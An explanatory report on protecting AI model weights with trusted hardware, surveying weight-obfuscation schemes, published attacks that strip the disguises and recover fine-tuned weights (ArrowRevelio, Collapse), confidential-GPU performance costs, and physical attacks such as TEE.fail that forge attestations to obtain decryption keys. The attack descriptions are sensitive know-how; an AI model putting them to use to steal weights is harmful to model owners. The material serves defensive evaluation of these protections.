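1. The TEE changes the weights and releases the changed version, O(W), to the GPU.
2. The GPU computes X·O(W).
3. The TEE corrects this product to get XW, the result of the original layer.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for a useful disguise. The corrected result must equal XW, the correction must take far less computation than the multiplication, and a thief who records everything the GPU receives and computes must not be able to build a surrogate about as accurate as the original model.

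A fully random mask is accurate and secure, but it saves no work. The TEE adds an unrelated random number to every weight, so the GPU receives W + R and returns

X(W + R) = XW + XR.

To get XW, the TEE has to subtract XR. R has as many entries as W and no pattern that would simplify the calculation, so computing XR takes as long as computing XW. In a layer of BERT base with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, each product needs 768 × 768 = 589,824 multiplications per token. The TEE cannot compute XR in advance because X depends on what the user types, so it could just as well compute XW itself without the GPU.

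### Four changes that are cheap to undo

Designers therefore choose changes with a simple structure. Each column of W holds the weights that produce one of the layer's outputs, and most disguises act on whole columns:

- A sparse mask S changes only a few weights.
- A low-rank mask L can change every weight, but everything it adds is a combination of a few secret directions. The number of directions is its rank, r. The TEE stores the mask as two thin matrices, A and Bᵀ, and computes (XA)Bᵀ instead of multiplying X by the full mask.
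- Column scaling D multiplies each column by a secret number.
- Column permutation Π puts the columns in a secret order.

The next table shows what the TEE must do to undo each change in the BERT layer. The times come from a prototype that Zhou and colleagues ran on a text of 768 tokens.

| Change | What the GPU receives | Multiplications or divisions per token | Time to undo | Schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
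| Sparse mask | W + S | About 5,900 if S changes 1% of the weights | 7.4 ms | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask | W + L | 1,536 at rank 1, 6,144 at rank 4 | 3.1 ms at rank 1, 9.5 ms at rank 4 | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
| Column scaling | WD | 768 | 0.9 ms | TSQP, SOTER, ArrowCloak |
| Column permutation | WΠ | None | 4.1 ms | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |

A permutation needs no arithmetic, but moving the numbers in memory takes time. The GPU's multiplication took only about 0.24 ms, and even the fastest correction took almost four times as long. These schemes are fast only compared with running the whole model in the TEE.

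NNSplitter alters a few influential weights. TSQP scales the weight columns of models that store their weights at low precision. TransLinkGuard uses different column orders in neighbouring layers, so the TEE must reorder one layer's results before the next layer can use them. Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) found statistical weaknesses in earlier disguises, so they proposed low-rank masks in *LoRO*. They report that a model protected by LoRO took 1.49 times as long as an unprotected one on average, while running everything in the TEE took 112 times as long.

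Most schemes use only one of the four changes, but ArrowCloak combines three. It might seem that a designer could gain security by adding more layers of disguise. Zhou and colleagues proved, however, that every efficient combination of the four changes, in any order, has the form

(W + S + L)DΠ.

Applying two permutations in a row gives another permutation, and the same holds for scalings. A sparse mask stays sparse when it is reordered or scaled, and the sum of two low-rank masks still has a fairly low rank. An attack that works on this form therefore threatens all the schemes in the table, as well as combinations of them that nobody has published yet.

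### Why column directions give the weights away

A column with two weights, such as (3, 4), can be drawn as an arrow that goes 3 units right and 4 units up. Scaling makes the arrow longer or shorter but doesn't turn it, and a permutation only changes the column's place among the other columns. Fine-tuning doesn't turn the arrow much either, so a private column usually points in nearly the same direction as the public column it came from.

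Suppose a private layer has the columns (3, 4) and (1, 0), and the public base model has (2.9, 4.1) and (1.1, 0.1) in the same positions. The TEE multiplies the private columns by 2 and 5 and swaps them, so the GPU receives (5, 0) and (6, 8). For the input (1, 2), the GPU returns (5, 22). The TEE swaps these two numbers back and divides them by 2 and 5 to get the correct result, (11, 1).

A thief can compare the disguised columns with the public ones by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles:

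similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b).

| Column on the GPU | Similarity to public column (2.9, 4.1) | Similarity to public column (1.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.577 | 0.996 |
| (6, 8) | 1.000 | 0.670 |

The matches reveal the original order, and the lengths give a good estimate of the scaling. The column (6, 8) has a length of 10 and its public counterpart about 5.02, which suggests that the TEE multiplied the private column by about 1.99. Dividing (6, 8) by 1.99 gives roughly (3.01, 4.02). This is closer to the private column (3, 4) than the public column is, so the thief has recovered some of what the owner's fine-tuning added. In real models, columns have hundreds or thousands of weights, so two unrelated columns are very unlikely to point the same way by chance.

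Masks only partly hide the directions of the weight columns. A sparse mask changes so few entries that a column's direction barely changes. A low-rank mask can change every column's direction a lot, but it only alters the columns along a few shared directions. If a column has 768 weights and the mask has rank 2, the column's components along 766 independent directions stay the same.

### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

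In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) exploited this weakness with an attack called ArrowMatch. The attack pairs disguised columns with public ones by direction, then corrects their lengths using labelled answers from the protected model. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, the researchers showed that five widely used schemes preserved the directions.

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak in the same paper as a repair. It turns each private column w before releasing it:

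disguised column = p·w + q·v.

Each column has its own secret numbers p and q, and all the columns in a layer share the secret direction v. The TEE also shuffles the columns. To correct the GPU's result, it needs only one additional product, Xv, plus some scaling and reordering. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts ArrowCloak's running time at roughly 1.5 times that of TSQP. However, ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch's success to nearly the black-box baseline.

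Wang and colleagues also argued that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers use as a basis for encryption. In LWE, someone chooses secret numbers s and publishes a random matrix A together with

b = As + e (mod q).

Here e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. The errors prevent ordinary algebra from revealing s, and for suitable choices of the numbers, nobody knows an efficient method that will. In the argument for ArrowCloak, the secret disguise took the place of s, and the small weight changes from fine-tuning that of e.

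*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* identifies three flaws in this argument, the most important being that its logic is backwards. To show that undoing ArrowCloak is as hard as solving LWE, its designers had to prove that anyone who could undo ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. They only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like LWE, which is possible for some easy problems too.

The argument also contains an arithmetic error in the step that converts fractions to whole numbers by multiplying each number by a constant and rounding the result. If the constant is 16, for example, 0.5 becomes 8, and 8 × 8 = 64. But 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which should become 4. The rewritten equation therefore doesn't follow from the original one.

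Finally, LWE requires a random matrix and independent errors, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights. Wang and colleagues had tested whether the fine-tuning changes followed a bell curve, as the errors in their argument should. In a BERT model, the changes passed this test in all 73 protected layers, but the attack described next still matched every disguised column to the right public one. The designers of MOSAIC, another protection system, had published a separate criticism of the LWE argument in July 2026.

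### How ArrowRevelio removes the shared direction

In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* presented an attack called ArrowRevelio, which gave evidence that ArrowCloak itself is weak, and not only the argument for its security. ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of the same vector v to each column, which makes v by far the strongest pattern in the disguised layer. In the three models they examined most closely, the researchers estimated v's direction to within 0.032 degrees.

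Once the attacker ignores that direction, the mask disappears and the rest of each column again resembles its public counterpart. ArrowRevelio can then match the columns and estimate the secret numbers. It preserves the private changes made during fine-tuning instead of replacing them with public weights. The attack needs the disguised weights and the right public base model, but no training data and no outputs from the protected model.

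The table gives its results for three classifiers. In the SST-2 test, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Agreement is the share of test inputs for which the stolen and original models gave the same answer.

| Model and task | Original accuracy | Stolen copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
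| BERT base, SST-2 | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The attack on BERT took 11.5 seconds. ArrowRevelio also worked on a model that outlines growths in medical images, and the copy's output agreed with the original's 98.35% of the time. Copies of two image generators were less exact, reproducing the main subject of a picture but changing details such as accessories and backgrounds.

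ArrowRevelio depends heavily on having the right public model. When the researchers compared the disguised GPT-2 with an independently trained model of the same architecture, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy was about as accurate as a coin toss. A model trained from scratch, with no earlier version published, is therefore much less vulnerable to this attack. Owners who start from a public model can't rely on keeping its name secret, because an attacker can try several candidates and compare their matching scores, which were 0.80 for the correct GPT-2 model and 0.01 for the independent one.

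### Noise prepared in advance

Training a model from scratch doesn't protect it from a weakness that Saini and colleagues described in February 2026, because their attack doesn't use a public model. The weakness concerns the noise that TransLinkGuard adds to intermediate values before rearranging them for the next layer. Without this noise, anyone who saw the values before and after this step could work out the secret order.

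As in TEESlice, the TEE later subtracts the noise's effect. If it creates fresh noise each time, it has to multiply the noise by the layer's weights itself. In tests with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and a 128-token prompt, this would have made the user wait 187 seconds for the first token. Storing ten noise patterns with their effects, and mixing them in random proportions, shortened the wait to 3.61 seconds. It also cut the secure memory needed for each layer from about 224 MB to 0.7 MB.

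Every mixture combines the same ten noise patterns, so the noise occupies only ten of the 14,336 possible directions in the layer that Saini and colleagues attacked. An attacker who observes enough mixtures can filter out those directions and see how the TEE reorders the values.

Storing more patterns slows the attack only in proportion to their number, and a TEE with 128 MB can hold at most about 56 per layer of this model. Using a random selection of patterns each time increases the number of observations the attacker needs, but the attack still succeeds.

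At 6.2 minutes a layer, copying the model's 32 layers would take about 3.3 hours, even with a simple single-core program. Each layer of the largest model, which has 405 billion weights, took about 101 minutes. The copied Llama 3 model matched the original's 82.34% accuracy on a test of school mathematics and produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

Saini and colleagues built their own version of TransLinkGuard with stored noise, so these results don't apply to a version that creates fresh noise every time, though that would be too slow for a chatbot. TSQP, like SOTER, checks the GPU's work with stored test inputs. In both, an attacker who learns to recognise the tests can answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

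### Collapse, an attack on the common form

ArrowRevelio removes ArrowCloak's mask but doesn't handle an added sparse mask. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues presented Collapse, an attack on the full form (W + S + L)DΠ.

Several schemes, including LoRO and ArrowCloak, regularly change their secrets so that an attacker can't study one disguise for long. But the weights underneath stay the same, so each change gives the attacker another disguised version of them, and comparing versions shows which parts belong to the weights and which to the masks. The Collapse attack also uses the public base model to restore the order of the columns and find the weights that a sparse mask has changed. It then fine-tunes the result on at most 1% as many labelled examples as the owner used for training.

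Changing the secrets more often can therefore make a model easier to steal, whereas changing keys in ordinary encryption usually limits the damage from a compromised key. Each new disguise reveals a little more about the same weights. Keeping the secrets fixed does not prevent theft either, because ArrowRevelio needs only one disguised version.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on a vision transformer, BERT base and two Qwen2.5 language models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. Pairing these models with different tasks gave ten cases for each scheme. The table shows the surrogates' average accuracy. In the middle column, the attacker fine-tuned the disguised weights without trying to undo the disguise.

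| Protection | Disguised weights, fine-tuned | After Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.61% | 90.54% |
| LoRO | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| All four changes together | 39.69% | 89.97% |

An attacker with the unprotected weights averaged 91.11%, and the black-box baseline was 62.51%. Collapse reached about 1.45 times the baseline, compared with 1.46 times for the unprotected weights. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences between schemes mean little. But every scheme left the surrogate at least 27 percentage points above the baseline on average, which is far too large a gap to be due to chance.

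These schemes had looked safe partly because fine-tuning the disguised weights directly gave worse results than ignoring them and starting from the public model (middle column). A designer who tested only that attack would have concluded that all six disguises worked. Tests against more skilled attackers can also mislead. Xiong and colleagues had reported a relative theft accuracy of 0.94 for LoRO and at least 3.37 for earlier schemes, but Collapse did just as well against LoRO as against the others.

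Collapse works only if the attacker can identify the public base model and record the disguised weights, and the device's owner can do both. Zhou and colleagues left out GPUs with their own protected mode, because these would hide the disguised weights too.

### Raising the rank of the mask

Researchers have proposed several repairs. *SLIM*, one of the newer proposals, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, says that the secure disguises are slow because they involve the TEE too often, and that the fast ones are insecure.

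One possible repair for ArrowCloak is to use many secret directions instead of one. A higher rank r mixes more of each private column with the mask, so the attacker can recover less of it, but the TEE's work grows in proportion to r. For each layer, the correction takes r × (inputs + outputs) multiplications per token, while the full calculation takes inputs × outputs.

Each block of BERT base has four layers of 768 × 768 weights and two of 768 × 3,072. Added up over all six layers, the TEE's share of the work is

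r × 13,824 ÷ 7,077,888 = r ÷ 512.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* tested higher ranks on BERT with SST-2:

| Rank of the mask | Stolen copy's agreement with the original | TEE's work compared with doing all the multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

SST-2 has only two possible answers, so 48.05% agreement is no better than guessing. At rank 512, however, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU. Lower ranks reduce that work but leave the attacker with a useful copy. Even the rank 512 result may overstate the protection, because the attacker had no labelled examples for repairing the copy. ArrowRevelio still matched 99.98% of the columns at that rank, which could give a thief a starting point for fine-tuning.

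### Mixing columns and rows

Another repair makes every disguised column a mixture of several private ones. In the earlier example, the TEE could release the sum of (3, 4) and (1, 0), which is (4, 4), and the sum of twice the first column and three times the second, which is (9, 8). Both new columns point closer to the public column (2.9, 4.1) than to (1.1, 0.1), so matching by direction no longer works. For the input (1, 2), the GPU returns (12, 25). The TEE recovers the correct result with two short sums:

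3 × 12 − 25 = 11 and 25 − 2 × 12 = 1.

Zhou and colleagues mix the rows of the weights in the same way, change the input to match, and combine this with the older masks. Against the Collapse attack, this reduced the surrogate's average accuracy over nine cases to 62.23%, compared with 89.67% for the best earlier disguise in each case. On average, the surrogate was no more accurate than the black-box baseline, but the ratio of its accuracy to the baseline's ranged from 0.78 to 1.31. The worst case for the owner was a small Qwen model on SST-2, where the surrogate reached 66.94% accuracy against a baseline of 51.17%.

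The mixing adds little to the running time. One block of BERT took 903 ms with mixing and 923 ms with ArrowCloak, of which the GPU's share was only about 5 ms and 6 ms, respectively. Most of the time went into transferring data and correcting results. The prototype was written for comparison rather than speed, so a finished product might be much faster.

The accuracy results are much weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues tested the new disguise only against Collapse, without adapting the attack to mixed columns and rows, and they don't claim that the disguise is secure in general. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was meant to stop, then failed against one designed to break it. In the version of the new disguise that Zhou and colleagues tested, each mixing step combines only two columns or rows, so an adapted attack might look for pairs instead of single columns.

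An earlier scheme, GroupCover, mixes columns in groups chosen by how similar the columns are. Zhou and colleagues warn that a thief might guess the groups from the public base model.

### Splitting the weights and adding decoys

*MirageNet*, by Zheng and colleagues, disguises image networks by splitting their kernels, the small grids of weights that the network slides across a picture. Its method, ConvShatter, subtracts a mix of shared kernels, in secret proportions, from each original kernel. The GPU receives the remainders, the shared kernels and some decoys in shuffled order, and applies them all to the picture. The TEE then uses the secret proportions to combine the useful results.

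In the designers' tests, accuracy for legitimate users didn't change. The thief's surrogate model reached 0.56 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.14 times for GroupCover and 2.60 times without protection. A result below 1 means only that the attack used the disguised weights badly, since the thief could have ignored them. Throughput was about 71% of a basic TEE-and-GPU system's, compared with 56% for GroupCover. The paper's summary gives a 16% reduction in overhead, but the writers left a note beside the figure to replace it with the real value.

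ConvShatter may not survive an adapted attack. In its faster version, all the kernels in a layer share the same secret proportions, so the owner subtracts the same combination from each kernel before releasing the model. This is a rank-1 mask, like ArrowCloak's. The shuffling would make the mask harder to remove, but Zheng and colleagues tested attacks that match similar kernels or look for decoys, not one that estimates a shared mask. ConvShatter also adds noise to intermediate values and calculates the noise's effect in advance, so it would have to avoid reusing a small set of noise patterns. Its designers have not yet extended it to attention, which language models need.

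### Disguising the whole model at once

Mao and colleagues designed Amulet to avoid sending every layer's results back to the TEE. It disguises weights from both sides with random matrices P and Q. In simplified form, if the TEE gives the GPU a matching disguised input, one layer computes

(XP⁻¹)(PWQ) = XWQ.

P⁻¹ cancels P, leaving only Q. The next layer's disguise can begin with Q⁻¹, which cancels Q without involving the TEE. The TEE therefore handles only the model's input and final result, however many layers the model has. Multiplying by full random matrices takes a lot of computation, but the TEE does this only once, before the user sends any queries.

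Non-linear functions are harder to disguise. A layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, for example, can't do so correctly after the disguise has added 5 and −3 together. Amulet packs the inputs of such a function into a larger matrix, hides their positions, and shrinks the result to its normal size afterwards. The extra calculations slow down the GPU.

Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on models from ResNet-18 to GPT-2. The protected models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as the unprotected ones, but were 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE. Only small rounding errors affected accuracy. They also give a proof that the disguised model reveals no information about the original weights. ArrowCloak's argument failed, so an owner should have a specialist check exactly what this proof covers. The attacker can choose any number of inputs and watch the GPU process them,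 which reveals more than the disguised weights alone.

If the proof covers such an attacker, Amulet could suit a laptop whose GPU is idle most of the time. It would be too expensive for the company that sells a model for spotting faults in machine parts, if its customers' servers are always busy. Even at Amulet's lowest slowdown, the additional servers would cost

(2.8 − 1) × $200,000 = $360,000 a year,

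while the protection is worth at most $120,000 over three years. LoRO's slowdown of 1.49 times would still add $98,000 a year, for a disguise that Collapse can remove.

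## Running the whole model inside protected hardware

Partitions and weight obfuscation both work around a TEE that is too small or too slow for the whole model. Recent server hardware has largely removed this obstacle, so an owner can now run an entire language model inside protected hardware, including the work on the GPU, without retraining the model or disguising its weights. With well-configured software, this slows the model by a few percent. The protection works well against intruders who can reach the machine only through software, but in 2025 researchers defeated it with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment.

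### From the encrypted file to the first answer

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the server's operator doesn't have. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The model's owner connects this virtual machine to a GPU in confidential mode, which encrypts data passing between the two.

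The owner first encrypts the weights on its own computers and uploads only the encrypted file. It sends the key to a key service, a program that the owner runs separately, ideally in another TEE. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that TDX protects memory but leaves disk encryption to the user. If the software writes decrypted weights to an unencrypted disk, the operator can copy them. The model still runs normally, so the owner sees nothing unusual. Searching a raw copy of the disk for a known sequence of weights would reveal the mistake.

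Next, the owner starts the virtual machine and the GPU in their confidential modes, using compatible software versions. For the H100, NVIDIA's release notes require recent GPU firmware, a server operating system with Linux kernel 6.12 or later for Intel or 6.11 or later for AMD, and version 2.5.0 or later of the program that checks the GPU's attestation. A GPU left in ordinary mode by mistake is hard to notice, since the model gives the same answers and may run faster. Even in confidential mode, the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other GPUs, according to Chrapek and colleagues. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts both.

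Attestation lets the owner check what is running. The processor signs a report containing measurements, or checksums, of the firmware and operating system that the virtual machine loaded at startup. The GPU signs a similar report, which includes a fresh random number from the verifier (the program that checks the reports) so that nobody can reuse an old report. The verifier traces the signatures back to the chip makers, checks that they haven't revoked the certificates, and compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. In tests reported in *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), the whole exchange took about 1.2 seconds.

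Attestation can fail on a GPU that is working normally. NVIDIA warns that some H100-generation GPUs permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. Drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so the verifier reports a measurement mismatch. An owner who turns off the check to get rid of the error also loses the protection.

A wrong "pass" is more dangerous because nothing stops working. Schambach and colleagues did not check some of the H200's measurements because their verifier had no reference values for them. They also skipped part of the processor's check because their server was a pre-production model. This was reasonable in a speed test, but the owner of a live system might not notice the gap unless the verifier logs every skipped item.

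If the reports match the owner's policy, the key service sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The policy has to cover the application as well as the virtual machine, because many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and read the data there. Schambach and colleagues therefore measure the application separately, give the key only to the application, and disable the functions that copy its memory to a file. The extra check took 0.015 seconds. An owner can test for this weakness by logging in as an administrator and looking for the key.

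The application then decrypts the weights and copies them to the GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this transfer at 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 GB per second normally. A 14 GB model would take 4 seconds to load instead of 0.3, and a terabyte of weights nearly five minutes instead of 19 seconds. The delay hardly matters if the weights stay on the GPU, but software that keeps moving them in and out to save memory becomes very slow.

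When inference is poorly configured, the GPU is often idle and uses less power than expected. The cause can be hard to find because confidential mode disables the GPU's detailed timing and profiling tools, which could reveal protected data. Asad and Grunseid mainly compared the total output of the same machine with confidential mode on and off.

Updating a driver or application changes the measurements, and the key service will not release the key until the owner has approved the new values. Servers that worked the day before may therefore fail to restart. The owner can avoid this by approving the new values before the update. Removing the old values afterwards is just as important. If they stay approved, nothing visibly goes wrong, but an attacker could start an outdated version with a known flaw and the key service would still give it the key.

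### What confidential mode costs in machines

Throughput is the amount of text that a machine produces in a given time. A loss of throughput means that the owner needs more GPUs for the same work:

GPUs needed = GPUs needed without protection ÷ (1 − loss).

Work that fills 100 ordinary GPUs needs about 103 protected ones if protection reduces throughput by 3%, and about 143 if it reduces throughput by 30%. Published measurements of the reduction span an even wider range.

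| Measurement | Hardware and model | Throughput lost | GPUs for 100 GPUs' worth of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, 7 billion weights | 4–8% | 104–109 |
| Mozilla | One H100, 7 and 30 billion weights | 15–17% | 118–121 |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, 8 billion weights, short texts | 35–63% | 154–269 |
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | One to eight B200s (Blackwell), several models | 1–3% | 101–103 |
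| Asad and Grunseid, stock software | One B200, 8 billion weights | 30–40% | 143–167 |

The Mozilla figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper gives throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but it divides the difference by the slower, confidential speed. Dividing by the normal speed gives losses of 15% and 17%. The paper also reports that answers took 20 to 30% longer. Users will notice the delay, but it doesn't necessarily require more machines, since a GPU can work on several requests at once.

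Confidential mode also lowered the load at which the larger model's throughput stopped growing, from about 40 simultaneous requests to 32. An owner who tests only under a light load may therefore buy too few GPUs.

### Why the measurements differ

Asad and Grunseid give the most detailed explanation. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each step the main processor sends the GPU many short commands. Confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each command. In one test with about 185 commands per step, the expected delay was

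185 × 12 microseconds = 2,220 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds.

The measured step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. The added delay per step is the same however much work the step contains, so it matters less when the GPU handles many requests together. This fits the results on older GPUs. Schambach and colleagues found the largest loss with one request at a time and the smallest with 64. The losses that Chrapek and colleagues measured also shrank with more requests and longer inputs.

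Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a step's commands and sending them together. In a test program with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the commands separately, but 1.04 times as long when it sent them together.

Stock software caused another large loss. It normally copies each finished token back to the main processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy, so it was busy only 57% of the time instead of 74%, and throughput dropped by up to 39%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a background process. With this change, a 72-billion-weight model typically lost about 1% of its throughput in tests, and 6.5% at worst.

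With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them causes a slowdown that software can't remove. The slowdown is greatest when the model reads a prompt and writes only a short answer. A model with 229 billion weights running on eight GPUs lost 14% of its throughput with answers of 256 tokens and about 1 to 4% with answers of 2,048 tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss for long answers to 1.5%. Training, which exchanges much more data between GPUs, typically lost 10 to 13%.

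Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in reporting small losses. But they compared both modes on the same server and published the poor results for unmodified software. Their background copying was not yet a standard feature of the programs they tested, so an owner who only switches on confidential mode should expect a loss closer to 30% than to 3%. The gap between the two H100 results is harder to explain, because Wang, Waqas and Smith didn't investigate the cause of the slowdown.

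For a large service, the configuration is worth a lot of engineering time. Using 103 GPUs instead of 143 saves between $530,000 and $1.05 million a year at the hourly prices that Denain and Wu assume, while an engineer paid $15,000 a month costs $180,000 a year.

A small model may not need a GPU. Older desktop TEEs could hold less than 100 MB, but current server processors can protect a whole language model. Chrapek and colleagues ran a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights entirely on a protected Intel processor. Its throughput fell by 5 to 11%, but it still produced text faster than people usually read. Throughput losses were larger for models that needed two processors, at 12 to 24% under TDX and much more under SGX. With few simultaneous requests, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much as the processor for the same amount of text, but the processor's cost advantage disappeared at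 around 128 requests.

### Running a model in a phone's protected area

Phones don't yet have confidential virtual machines, but most have Arm's TrustZone, which divides the device into an ordinary side for apps and a protected side for small security programs. TZ-LLM runs a whole language model on the protected side, so it has to fit gigabytes of weights into memory that the rest of the phone also needs.

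*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on a small computer board with 16 GB of memory. At 8 bits per weight, the largest takes up about 8 GB. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other apps, since even the best-equipped phones have at most 24 GB. Loading the model only when the user needs it would save memory but add 11.6 seconds to the wait for the first token. Clearing a large enough block of memory takes about 4 of those seconds, reading the file takes another 4, and starting the software takes most of the rest. Without the phone's AI chip, the model would then need another 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt.

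TZ-LLM shortens the wait by loading the weights in the order the model uses them. While the chip computes the first layers, the system reads and decrypts the next ones. It can also keep some early layers in protected memory between requests. Both sides of the phone share the AI chip, but only a small program on the protected side can start the model's computations. This program has about 1,000 lines of code, compared with more than 60,000 for the chip's normal driver, so it has far fewer places for security flaws.

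The reported first-token delay of 5 to 28% is relative to an unprotected model that also loads from storage each time. Compared with a model already in memory, TZ-LLM took up to 8.5 times as long to produce the first token. The difference shrank to 13 to 19% for 512-token prompts, because the model loaded during the computation. An assistant that answers many short questions would therefore feel much slower unless the phone kept part of the model in protected memory.

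App developers can't add TZ-LLM on their own, because it changes the phone's operating system and the software on the protected side. Its threat model also excludes physical attacks, since TrustZone doesn't require memory encryption. This is a serious gap because the likely thief of a model stored on a phone is the phone's owner. TZ-LLM would still stop an attacker who controls only the operating system, and that control is enough to steal most models from apps today.

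### Attacks on the protected hardware

Server TEEs always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same encrypted value. This made it practical to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 MB, but it also lets anyone who can observe the encrypted memory tell when a value at an address repeats, which two attacks exploit.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system. It worked on current Intel and AMD processors, and on Intel machines it recovered the secret keys that sign attestations.

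With such a key, a thief can steal a model without attacking the server that runs it. The thief takes the key from any genuine Intel processor and uses it to sign a false report that an ordinary computer is protected. The report passes the checks of the owner's key service, which then sends the key that decrypts the weights. GPU attestation doesn't prevent this. Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own, and then ran AI software without any protection.

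*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks the model more directly, by recording the pattern of repeated values in encrypted memory while the protected model runs. A separate neural network, trained beforehand, turns that pattern into weights for a substitute model that does the same task. The attacker doesn't need to send the model any inputs or know its architecture, and for a yes-or-no task a single run is enough.

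Yuan and colleagues produced more than 8,000 sets of weights this way, with accuracies of 77 to 97%. The method splits a task with many classes into separate yes-or-no decisions, so these figures may not be comparable with the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. They demonstrated the attack on AMD's SEV with models that classify inputs or predict numbers, so the results don't show that it would work on a large language model. The substitute isn't an exact copy, but it could be good enough for a thief who wants to avoid the cost of collecting training data.

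Other attacks use the timing and order of memory accesses. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes how to recover the weights of small networks in Intel's SGX from traces of their memory accesses. It recommends treating weights like cryptographic keys. Developers have long written cryptographic software to avoid such leaks, but machine-learning software has received much less attention. *DNN Latency Sequencing* shows that a model's architecture can also leak from SGX.

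Confidential GPUs have had less outside scrutiny than processors. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's design is proprietary and poorly documented, which makes it hard for security researchers to examine. So the lack of a published attack that reads weights directly from a confidential GPU is only modest evidence that no such attack exists.

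### The chip makers' replies

Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025), published the day the attack became public, confirms that the attack affects several generations of Xeon server processors but states that the company does not promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, security expert Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat such hardware is supposed to protect against. His criticism matters most to owners who bought the hardware so that they wouldn't have to trust whoever holds the server.

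A software update can't fix the affected processors, because the weakness is in the circuits that encrypt the memory. AMD's newest server processors hide encrypted memory from the software that manages virtual machines. This should block HyperTheft when the attacker has only software access, but Chuang and colleagues got around this protection with their recording device.

The remedies that appeared by 2026 instead try to establish where the processor is. A key service can reject any processor that is not on a list of machines known to be in secure buildings, so that a key taken from an unlisted processor is useless. Intel has also published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets a data centre's operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain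 company Ritual, notes that the software for this standard had not yet been released.

The essay also compares what the large cloud providers' attestations prove. The attestation for a standard confidential virtual machine at Google proves that the machine runs on genuine hardware with Google's firmware, but not that the hardware is in a Google building, because anyone could start the same published firmware on a server at home and get a similar report. Microsoft's attestation includes a signed statement that the machine is in its cloud, although outsiders can't fully verify the software beneath it. Google was reportedly working on a similar link between processor and data centre. Owners whose provider doesn't yet offer such a link can ask the provider for a list of approved processors.

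### A guarded data centre and a machine the attacker owns

To attach a recording device in a large provider's data centre, a thief has to get past guards, biometric locks and cameras, or recruit an employee who can. Once inside, the thief might need only about 15 minutes, by the essay's estimate. Confidential mode is useful because it stops the far larger number of people who could reach the server through software, such as other customers, remote intruders and most of the provider's own staff. The model's owner still has to trust the provider's physical security, and a government may be able to order the provider to cooperate without telling the owner.

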